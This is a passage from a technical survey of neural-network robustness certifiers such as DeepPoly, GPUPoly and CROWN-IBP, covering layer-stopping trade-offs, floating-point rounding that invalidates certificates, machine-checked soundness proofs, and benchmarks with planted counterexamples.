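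Even so, these proofs qualify the conclusion in *SoK* that no such relaxation can certify nontrivial robustness beyond ten layers. GPUPoly certified 23 percent of the 1,000 images on a 34-layer network at ε = 8/255. It also certified 65 percent on the 18-layer, PGD-trained ResNet18, though only for changes of about half a brightness step.

### Stopping at an earlier layer

GPUPoly's early stopping doesn't loosen the certificate, because it applies only to neurons that are already stable. DeepPoly's option of stopping after p layers and inserting the stored ranges can save more time, because it also shortens the backward passes for unstable neurons. The resulting bounds are still sound in real arithmetic, since the stored ranges hold for every allowed input, but they can be looser because they miss any cancellation that would have happened in earlier layers.

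In the small network, for example, stopping at x5 + x6 gives an upper bound on x7 of 2 + 2 = 4. One more substitution gives 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2, and since x3 and x4 are both at most 2, the bound is still 4. Only the last substitution, which cancels x2 and leaves x1 + 2, lowers the bound to 3. Substituting through one more layer can therefore leave a bound unchanged even when the next substitution would tighten it substantially.

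With a fixed p, backward substitution takes on the order of n³Lp operations, so the work grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. For six layers of 1,000 neurons and p = 2, the number of matrix products falls from 15 to 9.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off for DeepPoly by varying p from zero to the full depth of the network. Running time rose with p. Precision generally kept improving on ordinarily trained networks, but on PGD-trained networks it improved at first and then levelled off. A shorter pass may therefore help most on PGD-trained networks, where GPUPoly's early stopping helps least. But the two experiments used different networks, and those used to test different values of p were much smaller than ResNet18.

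### Intervals inside, one backward pass at the end

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which goes further by running the backward pass only from the margins and using interval bounds for the hidden layers. The lines it chooses to bound each activation are valid because the interval bounds are valid, but wide intervals make those lines loose.

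If the network has c outputs, the cost is of order n²Lc. In the six-layer example, computing the intervals takes about 12 million multiplications and the final pass takes 54 million, for a total of 66 million instead of 30 billion. Convolutions are also easier to handle because the pass starts from a small matrix of output weights. The program can apply standard transposed convolutions to this matrix instead of multiplying two large convolutional layers together. The advantage shrinks when the network has many classes.

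CROWN-IBP is too imprecise to certify networks trained without certification in mind. Müller, Serre and colleagues ran it on three such networks with the full MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set, and it produced no proofs, while GPUPoly produced 20,695. On networks trained with CROWN-IBP itself, the two certifiers often produced almost the same number of proofs, for example 3,289 against 3,298 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. By median time, CROWN-IBP was 40 to about 890 times as fast as GPUPoly on the ordinarily trained networks and 2 to 48 times as fast on the medium-sized networks trained for certification. However, its implementation doesn't account for rounding.

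CROWN-IBP was designed mainly for training, which requires computing bounds for every image many times. By 2019, interval training had produced better certified networks than training on tighter linear bounds, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for the reason. They trained a small MNIST network on intervals and certified it at ε = 0.3 using three methods. Interval bounds failed to prove correct classification for 10.68 percent of test images, CROWN for 65.26 percent, and Wong and Kolter's bounds for 97.77 percent. The tighter methods did worse because training had fitted the weights to interval bounds.

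They conjecture that intervals train well because computing them resembles running an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth, which gradient descent handles easily. Training on linear bounds seems to tighten them by keeping the weights small, which limits what the network can learn. In one MNIST run with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, the norm of a convolutional layer's weights didn't grow as ε increased and began to fall at about ε = 0.2. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing. This evidence comes from a single small network, and the paper presents the explanation as a conjecture.

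At the start of training, interval bounds are so loose that the loss gives little guidance. CROWN-IBP training therefore uses a weighted average of two lower bounds on each margin, one from the backward pass and one from intervals. The average is valid because both bounds are. The weight usually starts entirely on the backward pass and moves to intervals as ε grows. By then, training has made the interval bounds tight, and the two bounds are nearly equal.

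The table compares the two methods on the largest architecture tested. "No proof" is the share of test images without a proof of correct classification, and the figures are for the best of three training schedules. The last two columns describe the CROWN-IBP network.

| Dataset and ε | Intervals: no proof | CROWN-IBP: no proof | Errors under attack | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% | 6.05% | 1.82% |
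| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% | 9.47% | 2.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% | 40.28% | 28.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% | 65.42% | 54.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% | 75.23% | 66.06% |

The gain is largest on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the only setting where training and certification used the backward pass to the end. At larger ε, interval bounds replaced it, and its tighter bound helped only at the start of training. That could still determine whether training succeeded. Among eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 architectures trained at 8/255 with one of the schedules, the worst network trained with intervals alone left 97.93 percent of images without a proof, which means that training had failed. The worst network trained with CROWN-IBP left 76.66 percent without one.

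On some of these networks, certification left little room for improvement. On one, at a perturbation size of 8/255, only 1.5 percent of images were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. The remaining problem was accuracy, since the network misclassified 54 percent of unchanged images.

### Generating the tensor code

Each of these variants needs its own efficient implementation. Researchers usually define a certifier by its rules for a single neuron, but a fast program has to process whole layers as tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions). Neuton, the compiler that Singh, Sarita and colleagues used for the experiment with variable p, automatically translates rules written in the ConstraintFlow language into such a program, and changing p takes one line in the ConstraintFlow specification.

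The translation is easy to get wrong. For example, multiplying a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix entry by entry can match the list to either the rows or the columns. Both versions run without an error message, but only one agrees with the rule for a single neuron, and the other can make the certifier unsound. Neuton records what each dimension stands for and uses this to choose between them. The paper proves that the generated program computes the same values as the original rules if the underlying tensor operations are correct, but this does not establish that the rules themselves are sound.

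A literal translation would also be far too slow. To substitute for m neurons in a network of n neurons, it would copy both coefficient arrays, multiply them entry by entry into an array of size m × n × n, and add up the results. For m = 1,000 and n = 6,000, that array has 36 billion entries. Neuton detects this pattern and replaces it with one matrix multiplication. It also stores coefficients in blocks that match the network's layers, with compact forms for ReLUs and convolutions, similar to GPUPoly's patches. Without these two improvements, the generated programs took 30 times as long on average.

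On 32 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Neuton's DeepPoly ran on average 13.3 times as fast as *ERAN*'s, though part of the speedup may come from batching, since *ERAN* analyses one input at a time. It ran at 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA, which uses algorithmic shortcuts that Neuton lacks. Neuton and auto_LiRPA ran CROWN-IBP equally fast.

The same experiments included previously untested certifiers. ReuseCert reuses expressions from earlier backward passes in later layers. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks, but its average precision was 53 percent, compared with 74 percent for DeepPoly. ZID uses DeepZ for the early layers, intervals for the middle ones and DeepPoly for the last. It was faster than DeepPoly on every network and averaged 51 percent precision, compared with 23 percent for intervals alone. SkipPoly substitutes two layers at a time. It matched DeepPoly's precision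 on all 32 networks but was slower on half of them.

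## Rounding errors: certificates that fail on the deployed network

The soundness proofs for these certifiers treat a network's weights and scores as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of almost every operation. A certificate can therefore guarantee that the margin stays positive either for the network as a mathematical function or for the program that runs it, and the first guarantee doesn't imply the second.

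A sum of four numbers shows the difference. Suppose a network computes its margin as

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 − 0.5,

which equals 0.5. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2^24 = 16,777,216 it can represent only even numbers. Working from left to right, the program rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24, subtracts 2^24 to get 0, and ends with −0.5. The sign is wrong, so the program predicts the rival class. It would get the correct 0.5 if it subtracted 2^24 before adding 1, or if it used 64-bit numbers.

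### Rounding in the certifier and in the network

A certifier also rounds its calculations, so it may report a lower bound of 0.0000001 on a margin when the exact calculation would give a slightly negative number. Its developers can correct for this because they control every operation it performs.

Certifiers usually don't control how the deployed network runs, but its output depends on the number format, the processor, the software library and the order in which the program adds the terms of each weighted sum. Graphics processors add many terms in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next, so one input may have several possible outputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued network, from practical soundness, which requires a positive margin for every output the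 deployed program might produce. Running the certifier in exact arithmetic ensures only theoretical soundness.

A deployed ReLU network also behaves differently from the same network in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one pixel of an image by at most a millionth and recorded the scores. No ReLU switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly, but the recorded scores jumped irregularly.

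### How DeepPoly encloses its own rounding errors

Singh and colleagues make DeepPoly's bounds safe by computing with intervals that contain the exact values:

1. Store each coefficient and constant of a linear constraint as an interval [w⁻, w⁺] whose ends are floating-point numbers.
2. In every operation, round the lower end down and the upper end up.
3. During backward substitution, use a neuron's lower constraint if w⁻ ≥ 0 and its upper constraint if w⁺ ≤ 0. (This is for a lower bound; an upper bound swaps the two.)
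4. If the interval contains zero in its interior, the sign of the coefficient is unknown. Replace the whole term with a number, the smallest product of any coefficient in [w⁻, w⁺] and any neuron value between the stored bounds l and u.
5. When only a constant interval remains, take its lower end as the bound.

An example with three decimal places shows why step 2 matters. For a ReLU with l = −1 and u = 2, the upper line has slope 2/3 and constant 2/3. If a program truncated both to 0.666, the line would reach only 1.998 at z = 2, where the ReLU outputs 2, so the bound would be invalid. DeepPoly instead stores each as the interval [0.666, 0.667]. The largest value these intervals allow is 2.001 at z = 2 and 0.001 at z = −1, so the ReLU stays below the line at both ends. The lower line doesn't have this problem because its slope is either 0 or 1, and both are exact.

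Step 4 matters when terms should cancel. In the small network of Singh and colleagues, the margin contains x10 − x10, and the coefficient is exactly zero because both weights are 1. With other weights, rounding might leave an interval such as [−10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁸]. Since x10 lies between 0 and 2, DeepPoly would replace the term with its lower bound, −2 × 10⁻⁸. This discards the dependence of x10 on earlier neurons, but the coefficient is so small that the bound hardly changes. The loss is larger when many coefficients have uncertain signs or the neurons have wide ranges.

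Sigmoid and tanh need an additional check. When l and u are close together, computing a slope means dividing one tiny difference by another, which leaves few accurate digits. The resulting upper line can cross the curve before u. Singh and colleagues report that this happens often for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects such cases and uses constant bounds instead, with the function's value at l rounded down as the lower bound and its value at u rounded up as the upper bound.

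### GPUPoly and the price of the intervals

GPUPoly uses the same interval coefficients. Müller and colleagues also want its bounds to contain every result the network could produce under different rounding modes and orders of operations. To account for different orders, GPUPoly moves each term of a sum to the next representable number in the direction that loosens the bound, following a technique Miné published in 2004.

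Storing each number as an interval doubles the memory. It also rules out the standard matrix libraries, which don't round the two ends of an interval in opposite directions, so GPUPoly uses its own matrix multiplication, built around a custom multiply-and-add operation.

The loss of precision from accounting for rounding varies widely. Müller and colleagues accounted for it and still proved robustness for 8,885 of the 9,901 correctly classified MNIST images on an ordinarily trained network with 88,000 neurons, at ε = 8/255. But when Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested five image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of them. Even a modified version that allowed for too little rounding lost most of its real-arithmetic certificates on three of the five.

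The number format probably explains part of such losses. The relative error of one operation is up to 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and up to 2⁻⁵³, about 500 million times smaller, in 64-bit arithmetic, and backward substitution multiplies the intervals at every layer. Murray compares GPUPoly with his own certifier, which verified more images on four of the five models and almost as many on the fifth. The networks were also trained for his type of certifier, so the comparison may not carry over to other networks.

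### Which tools claim to account for rounding

ETH Zurich's SRI Lab describes its tool *ERAN* as sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs DeepZ, DeepPoly or GPUPoly on their own. The lab doesn't extend this claim to the external solver for linear and mixed-integer programs that RefineZono and RefinePoly use to tighten the bounds of DeepZ and DeepPoly.

Singh and colleagues call Fast-Lin and the exact solver Reluplex unsound for floating-point arithmetic. For example, if the program rounds down the slope d of Fast-Lin's upper line, d·(z − l), the line falls below the ReLU at z = u. The proof by Weng and colleagues still holds because it is about real numbers. Singh and colleagues consider it non-trivial to adapt the method to floating-point arithmetic, and they compared DeepPoly with Fast-Lin even though Fast-Lin could produce false certificates.

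The CROWN family's certificates are also best read as claims about real arithmetic. The CROWN-IBP implementation that Müller and colleagues tested in 2021 came from the developers of CROWN and auto_LiRPA, and it doesn't account for rounding. LeCates and Wu write that today's leading tools don't either. Murray, in 2026, knew of no public verifier besides *ERAN* that was sound in floating point and had been shown to work on networks as large as his. By that account, α,β-CROWN, the complete verifier built on auto_LiRPA, would fail at least one of these conditions. All three statements come from developers of other tools.

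Szász and colleagues view CROWN more favorably, listing it among the methods that handle floating-point issues and bound the real-valued output correctly. One of their own experiments, described below, gives a reason to doubt this for 32-bit arithmetic.

### False certificates from complete verifiers

A complete verifier is more exposed to rounding than an incomplete one because its answers leave no room for error. Jia and Rinard prove this with a continuity argument. Let f(x0) be the smallest margin in the ball around an image x0. In real arithmetic, f changes continuously with x0, so if it is positive for some images and negative for others, it takes every value in between. These values include positive ones smaller than any rounding error, and a complete verifier certifies those images too.

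Jia and Rinard looked for such images with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a commercial mixed-integer solver. The networks were two small, adversarially trained convolutional classifiers, one for MNIST with ε = 0.1 and one for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. For each dataset, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then searched the ball around each darkened image for an image that the running network would misclassify, and repeated the search for five implementations of convolution in PyTorch. The table gives the number of certificates, out of 32, that they refuted.

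| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. In 18 of these, no random search was necessary, because the image that MIPVerify had placed close to the boundary was already on the wrong side for the deployed network. Winograd convolution, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, had the most failed certificates on both datasets. The other 238 cases don't confirm the certificates, since in many of them the solver ran out of time before it got close enough to the boundary.

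Jia and Rinard adjusted each image to the point where rounding would matter, so these figures don't measure how often certificates fail on ordinary photographs. But they didn't alter the weights, so anyone who can choose the inputs to a certified network could adjust them in the same way.

CROWN's looser bounds protected it in this experiment. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. The looser bounds did not prevent failures when Jia and Rinard also chose the weights. They built a small network in which CROWN proved that one score would always be the highest by a tiny amount, and then found misclassified inputs for all five implementations. CROWN had merged layers whose ReLUs were always on into a single layer. Merging them is exact for real numbers, but the merged layer rounds differently from the separate layers that the network runs. An attacker might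 supply such a network to someone who uses a certifier to decide whether to trust it.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues added a second behaviour to a network, designed so that numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver would hide it from the verifier. Szász and colleagues later ran a network of this kind through several verifiers. MIPVerify, RefinePoly and MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, wrongly certified images, and RefineZono stopped with a solver error. DeepPoly, DeepZ and the 64-bit CROWN verifiers didn't certify any images. The results for RefinePoly and DeepPoly match the exception in *ERAN*'s claim, since RefinePoly differs from DeepPoly mainly in using an external solver.

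### Summation order and precision

According to Szász and colleagues, when interval arithmetic with outward rounding is used to sum fixed numbers, the interval always contains the exact result. It also contains the floating-point result if the deployed program adds the numbers in the same order and precision, but it may not if the program adds them in a different order.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 1) + 2^24 involves no rounding, so a verifier that adds in this order gets an interval containing only 2^24 + 2. A deployed program that computes (2^24 + 1) + 1 rounds twice and gets 2^24, which lies outside the interval. DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to ordinary interval arithmetic for such a sum, because it has no neurons to relax and no terms to cancel.

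Miné's extra error terms don't cover every order of addition. Szász and colleagues prove this for the version used in the zonotope verifiers, with a sum of nine ones and 2^24. If the program starts with 2^24, rounding discards each 1 it adds, and it returns 2^24. If the verifier starts with the ones, its lower bound stays above 2^24 even after the error terms widen it, so the bound excludes the program's result. GPUPoly relies on the same technique to cover all orders, so the proof casts doubt on that part of its guarantee, although Szász and colleagues didn't test GPUPoly.

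A verifier could in principle look for the summation order that gives the smallest result, but no simple rule finds it. For example, with rounding to the nearest number, adding 2^24 and three copies of 1.25 from largest to smallest gives 2^24 + 6, while adding them from smallest to largest gives 2^24 + 4. With other numbers, adding from largest to smallest can give the smaller result. Szász and colleagues suspect but don't prove that the general problem is NP-hard.

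To test real verifiers, they modified an MNIST classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained for certification. Each modified network contained a hidden switch triggered by the computer's precision or summation order, regardless of the input image. The network's accuracy was 98.11 percent normally and 0.11 percent when the switch was triggered.

They ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (two were tested), CPU or GPU, and batch size of 1 or 10 images. The first network malfunctioned in five environments, the second in one and the third in none. With PyTorch on a GPU, changing only the batch size from 1 to 10 raised the first network's accuracy from 0.11 percent to 98.11 percent.

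Szász and colleagues then gave each verifier the first 100 MNIST test images. In the table, "caught" means the verifier certified none of them, and "missed" means it certified at least some. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN combine CROWN's bounds with branch and bound.

| Verifier | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed |
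| β-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| RefinePoly | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| DeepZ | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

Every verifier missed the precision switch and the hardest order switch. DeepPoly and DeepZ may have succeeded on the second of the order-sensitive networks by luck. Szász and colleagues suggest that these two verifiers happened to compute wider intervals, or happened to add the terms in an order that exposed the switch.

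Most of these certificates are correct for the real-valued network, whose switch stays off, and are wrong only for some of the ways to run it. None of the eight environments used the harmful order for the third order-sensitive network, but the user of a verifier can rarely rule that order out.

The 32-bit version of β-CROWN missed a switch that turns on in 64-bit arithmetic. The switch depends on a sum that 64-bit arithmetic computes exactly, so it should turn on in the real-valued network too. If so, the certificate was false even for the real-valued network, and outward rounding would have prevented the error.

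### Are the errors too small to matter?

Rounding errors on ordinary networks may be too small compared with the margins to invalidate a certificate. Suppose a certifier proves that the real-valued margin is at least m throughout the ball, and the deployed program's margin never differs from the real one by more than e. Then the deployed network is robust whenever m > e. A loose bound leaves extra room for error, because the true margin is then larger than m. But a binary search for the certified radius ends where m is close to zero, and α-CROWN may stop as soon as m is positive, so m may not exceed e.

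Murray tested the reply with a certifier that computes in exact rational arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change with the input, instead of propagating linear bounds. It certifies an image if the margin exceeds this constant times ε. Like CROWN, it is incomplete and usually leaves some slack. Murray used 32-bit classifiers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 balls of radius 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141.

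False certificates exist on all three networks, but only at very small radii. Murray searched for points near the decision boundary and collected 30 counterexamples per network, at radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 64-bit arithmetic the radii were at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and in 16-bit arithmetic they ranged from 0.0004 to 0.009, which is still well below the standard radii but no longer negligible.

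He then searched around every certified test image at the standard radius, considering only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, and found no counterexample on any of the three networks. This supports the reply for naturally trained networks and ordinary images but doesn't prove it, because the search could have missed a counterexample.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights in ways that almost cancel in real arithmetic but make the rounding errors about a million times larger. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. The search refuted 24 of these certificates. It refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST, or 2.5 percent, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 percent. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples. The certifier's real-valued calculation could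 not distinguish the altered networks from the originals.

So the reply is valid for a loose certifier when the network comes from a trusted source and nobody has chosen the images to lie near the boundary. It fails for a complete verifier if an attacker chooses the images, as Jia and Rinard showed, and for a loose certifier if an attacker chooses the weights. Certifying a slightly larger ε than necessary doesn't solve the problem in general, because an attacker can also increase the rounding errors.

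Murray's own solution computes an upper bound on e for the whole ball and requires the margin to exceed that bound as well. His method certified whole test sets in milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted. It verified only slightly less accuracy than the real-arithmetic certifier, except on CIFAR-10, where the loss was larger. The method assumes that the program rounds the result of each operation to the nearest floating-point number. It covers ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh, whose floating-point versions add further errors.

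Szász and colleagues suggest that bound propagation could give valid certificates if the deployment is deterministic, but the certifier must use the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network. Jia and Rinard recommend specifying which implementations every sound verifier's results cover, because a switch to Winograd convolution or a shorter number format can invalidate those results.

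Jia and Rinard also describe a way to remove the errors. Suppose all activations are multiples of a number s0 and all weights are multiples of s1. Every exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s0·s1. If the computed sum is off by at most E, and s0·s1 is larger than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s0·s1 recovers the exact value. The deployed network then computes the same function as it would in exact arithmetic, whatever the order of the additions, but developers have to train and verify it with weights and activations restricted to these multiples.

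## Checking the certifiers: machine proofs and tests with known counterexamples

A certifier can issue false certificates even without rounding errors. A bounding line may cut through the function it should enclose, or the program may not implement the rule its developers proved. Developers usually prove their rules by hand and then modify the algorithm in code to make it faster, so the original proof may not cover the new version.

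### DeepPoly in 13 lines

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language for writing a certifier's rules separately from the code that runs them. A specification lists what the certifier stores for each neuron and which constraints the neuron's value must satisfy. It also gives one rule per operation and the order in which to process the neurons. The DeepPoly specification takes 13 lines, while the existing implementation has thousands of lines of C.

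The specification keeps DeepPoly's two numbers, l and u, and two linear expressions, L and U, for each neuron, and requires the neuron's value to satisfy all four bounds. If a ReLU has input z with stored numbers l and u, the rule stores the following for its output y:

| Case | Lower number | Upper number | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | l | u | z | z |
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
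| l < 0 < u | 0 | u | 0 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

This is the DeepPoly-0 variant, which uses the flat line for every unstable neuron.

### The proof obligation for one operation

ProveSound checks such a specification automatically. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, reduce soundness to one statement per operation: if the input neurons satisfy their constraints, the output neuron must satisfy the constraints that the rule gives it. For the unstable case of the ReLU rule, the statement is

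l < 0 < u, l ≤ z ≤ u, L ≤ z ≤ U and y = max(0, z) together imply 0 ≤ y ≤ u and 0 ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

ProveSound uses Z3, a solver for logical formulas over numbers, to check whether the premises can hold while the conclusion fails. If Z3 shows that this is impossible, the rule is sound. Otherwise, Z3 returns a counterexample.

Suppose a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the upper line, making it u(z + l)/(u − l). With l = −1, u = 2 and z = 2, the ReLU outputs 2, but the faulty line gives an upper bound of 2/3. These values satisfy the premises but violate the conclusion, so they are a counterexample.

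The statement must hold for networks of any depth, width and connections, so ProveSound builds a symbolic network that contains only the neurons the rule uses. For the ReLU rule, these are the input and output neurons. Their values, stored numbers and linear expressions are all unknowns, and ProveSound assumes nothing about the rest of the network. Every ReLU in a real network corresponds to one way of filling in these unknowns, so a proof for the symbolic network applies to every such ReLU.

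Some rules go further back, for example by replacing z in the upper line with z's own upper expression. ProveSound then writes that expression as a constant plus a weighted sum of new neurons, with unknown weights, and assumes that the new neurons satisfy their constraints too. The number of layers is unlimited, but the number of terms has to be fixed in advance. In the main experiments, the limit was 2,048 for weighted sums and 10 for max-pooling.

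Backward substitution is harder to check because the number of steps depends on the network's depth. The user must supply a property that holds throughout the loop, which for a lower bound is that the current expression is at most the neuron's value. ProveSound checks that this property holds at the start and that one more substitution preserves it, which is the same induction as in DeepPoly's hand-written proof. If the property is too weak, the check can fail even though the rule is sound. For specifications with neither such loops nor calls to external solvers, Singh, Sarita and colleagues prove that ProveSound can verify every sound rule within the size limits.

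### A rule that is wrong in one domain and right in another

A ReLU rule that stores 0 as the numeric lower bound but uses y ≥ z as the lower line breaks DeepPoly's invariant, because the lines still allow the point z = l, y = l. The hand-written proof therefore fails for this rule.

ProveSound would accept the same rule, because its version of the domain also treats the stored numbers as constraints. For the lower bounds, it only has to prove that max(0, z) is at least 0 and at least z, which is true. A machine proof therefore holds only under the constraints in the specification, and a rule proved sound for one domain may be unsound in another.

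Singh, Sarita and colleagues use this more permissive domain to prove a family of rules at once. Their SymPoly certifier stores 0 as the lower number and uses the lower line ((1 + s)/2)·z, where s can be any number from −1 to 1. The slope can therefore be any number from 0 to 1, which includes the slopes used by Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and CROWN and any that α-CROWN might reach by gradient ascent.

### Which certifiers passed, and how long it took

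The 2025 experiments ran on a processor with 16 threads. The table gives the time Z3 took to prove each correct rule and, for two operations, the time ProveSound took to find an error that Singh, Sarita and colleagues had inserted. RefineZono adds solver calls to DeepZ, Hybrid Zonotope is another zonotope method, and Vegas also analyses the network from output to input.

| Certifier | ReLU: proof | Weighted sum: proof | Weighted sum: error | Max-pooling: proof | Max-pooling: error |
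|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly/CROWN | 1.5 s | 890 s | 10 s | 197 s | 1,396 s |
| DeepZ | 0.5 s | 855 s | 833 s | 365 s | 1,781 s |
| RefineZono | 1.0 s | 330 s | 153 s | 376 s | 1,452 s |
| Intervals | 0.5 s | 541 s | 184 s | 4.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.0 s | – | – | 10.6 s | 2.9 s |
| Vegas (backward part) | 0.6 s | 25 s | 26 s | – | – |

A developer has to run the proof only once for each rule, so even 15 minutes for DeepPoly's weighted sum is short compared with writing a proof by hand. In the newer figures, finding the error in an incorrect version of DeepPoly's max-pooling rule took seven times as long as proving the correct one. The 2024 paper had reported that finding an error in weighted sums and max-pooling always took less time than proving the correct rule, since one counterexample is enough.

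ProveSound also verified rules for five activation functions that the existing certifiers didn't support, such as HardSwish, a piecewise approximation of a smooth function, and modified versions of DeepPoly, including one that substitutes back only two layers. The 2024 paper makes a small improvement to DeepPoly's max-pooling rule, which treats an input as the largest only if its range lies strictly above all the others. If the inputs range over [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3], the third is never smaller than the others, but it fails this test because its range touches the second's at 2. The improved rule accepts such ties, and the checker proved that this is sound.

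Singh, Sarita and colleagues created all the errors in these experiments themselves by randomly swapping plus and minus, maximum and minimum, upper and lower bounds, or input and output neurons. They report that the checker caught the faulty rules, but they don't report an error in the published rules of any existing certifier.

A soundness proof also doesn't show that a bound is useful. The HardSwish rule in the paper's printed specification is sound, but for l = −4 and u = 2 its upper line is six times as steep as necessary. The line reaches 10 at z = 2, where the function's value is about 1.7.

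ProveSound can't yet check sigmoid or tanh, because the exponential function may make the formulas undecidable. The linear bounds that CROWN and DeepPoly use for these functions still depend on hand-written proofs. The solver also works with real numbers, so its proofs don't rule out the rounding failures that Szász and colleagues demonstrated.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses a language model to propose new rules and checks them with ProveSound. When a rule fails, the framework uses the counterexamples to estimate how far the rule is from being sound. It can't compute this distance exactly, because soundness is a condition on infinitely many abstract elements.

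### Networks with planted counterexamples

Most verifiers in use are large programs that were not generated from a checked specification, so their developers also need tests. When two verifiers disagree, one has issued a certificate and the other has reported a counterexample. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) identifies the faulty verifier by running the network on the counterexample. If the network violates the property there, the verifier that issued the certificate is faulty. Otherwise, the other one is.

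This method fails when no verifier finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, no participant found a counterexample on a benchmark of vision transformers, and a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every instance. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and introduces a set of networks for which the right answer is known in advance.

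They trained 26 small networks on random two-class data with 10 to 75 input values. For each network, they chose ten inputs and planted a counterexample in the ℓ∞ ball around each one, changing every coordinate by at least 98 percent of ε. Another ten inputs per network have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every certificate is false.

The training has two conflicting goals. The network must misclassify the planted points, but attacks must not find them, because many verifiers run an attack first and would never reach the proof stage. Zhou and colleagues therefore used two techniques:

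- The loss for a planted point stops pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier to find.
- Adversarial training reuses the attacks from the last 300 rounds for each input. With only the latest attack, training produced no hidden counterexamples in their test.

They then attacked each ball with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 gradient steps each, and with a standard collection of other attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted points. On two networks where they measured the distance, these points were on average 0.0003 and 0.0007 from an input that the network classifies correctly, while ε was 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

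Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per instance. The table gives the number of false certificates, calculated from the percentages they reported, for every network that had any. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is from splitting neurons into cases and the second is from splitting the input region.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
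|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, the library that both use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of neurons with its mean. The library's code treated every window as moving by its own width, so that windows never overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without warning for networks where they do. Its developers have since fixed this. Comparing the two verifiers would not have revealed the error, because they shared it. ProveSound verified DeepPoly's average-pooling rule in 0.4 seconds, but a proof of the rule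 would not have revealed the error either, because the fault was in the code. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

No verifier issued a false certificate on the 16 networks with only ReLUs and ordinary convolutional or fully connected layers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued none on any network, but this is weak evidence of soundness, because a verifier also passes the test if its bounds are too loose to prove anything. Neither supports the vision transformers, and on the average-pooling and tanh networks they certified nothing, even for the inputs without planted counterexamples.

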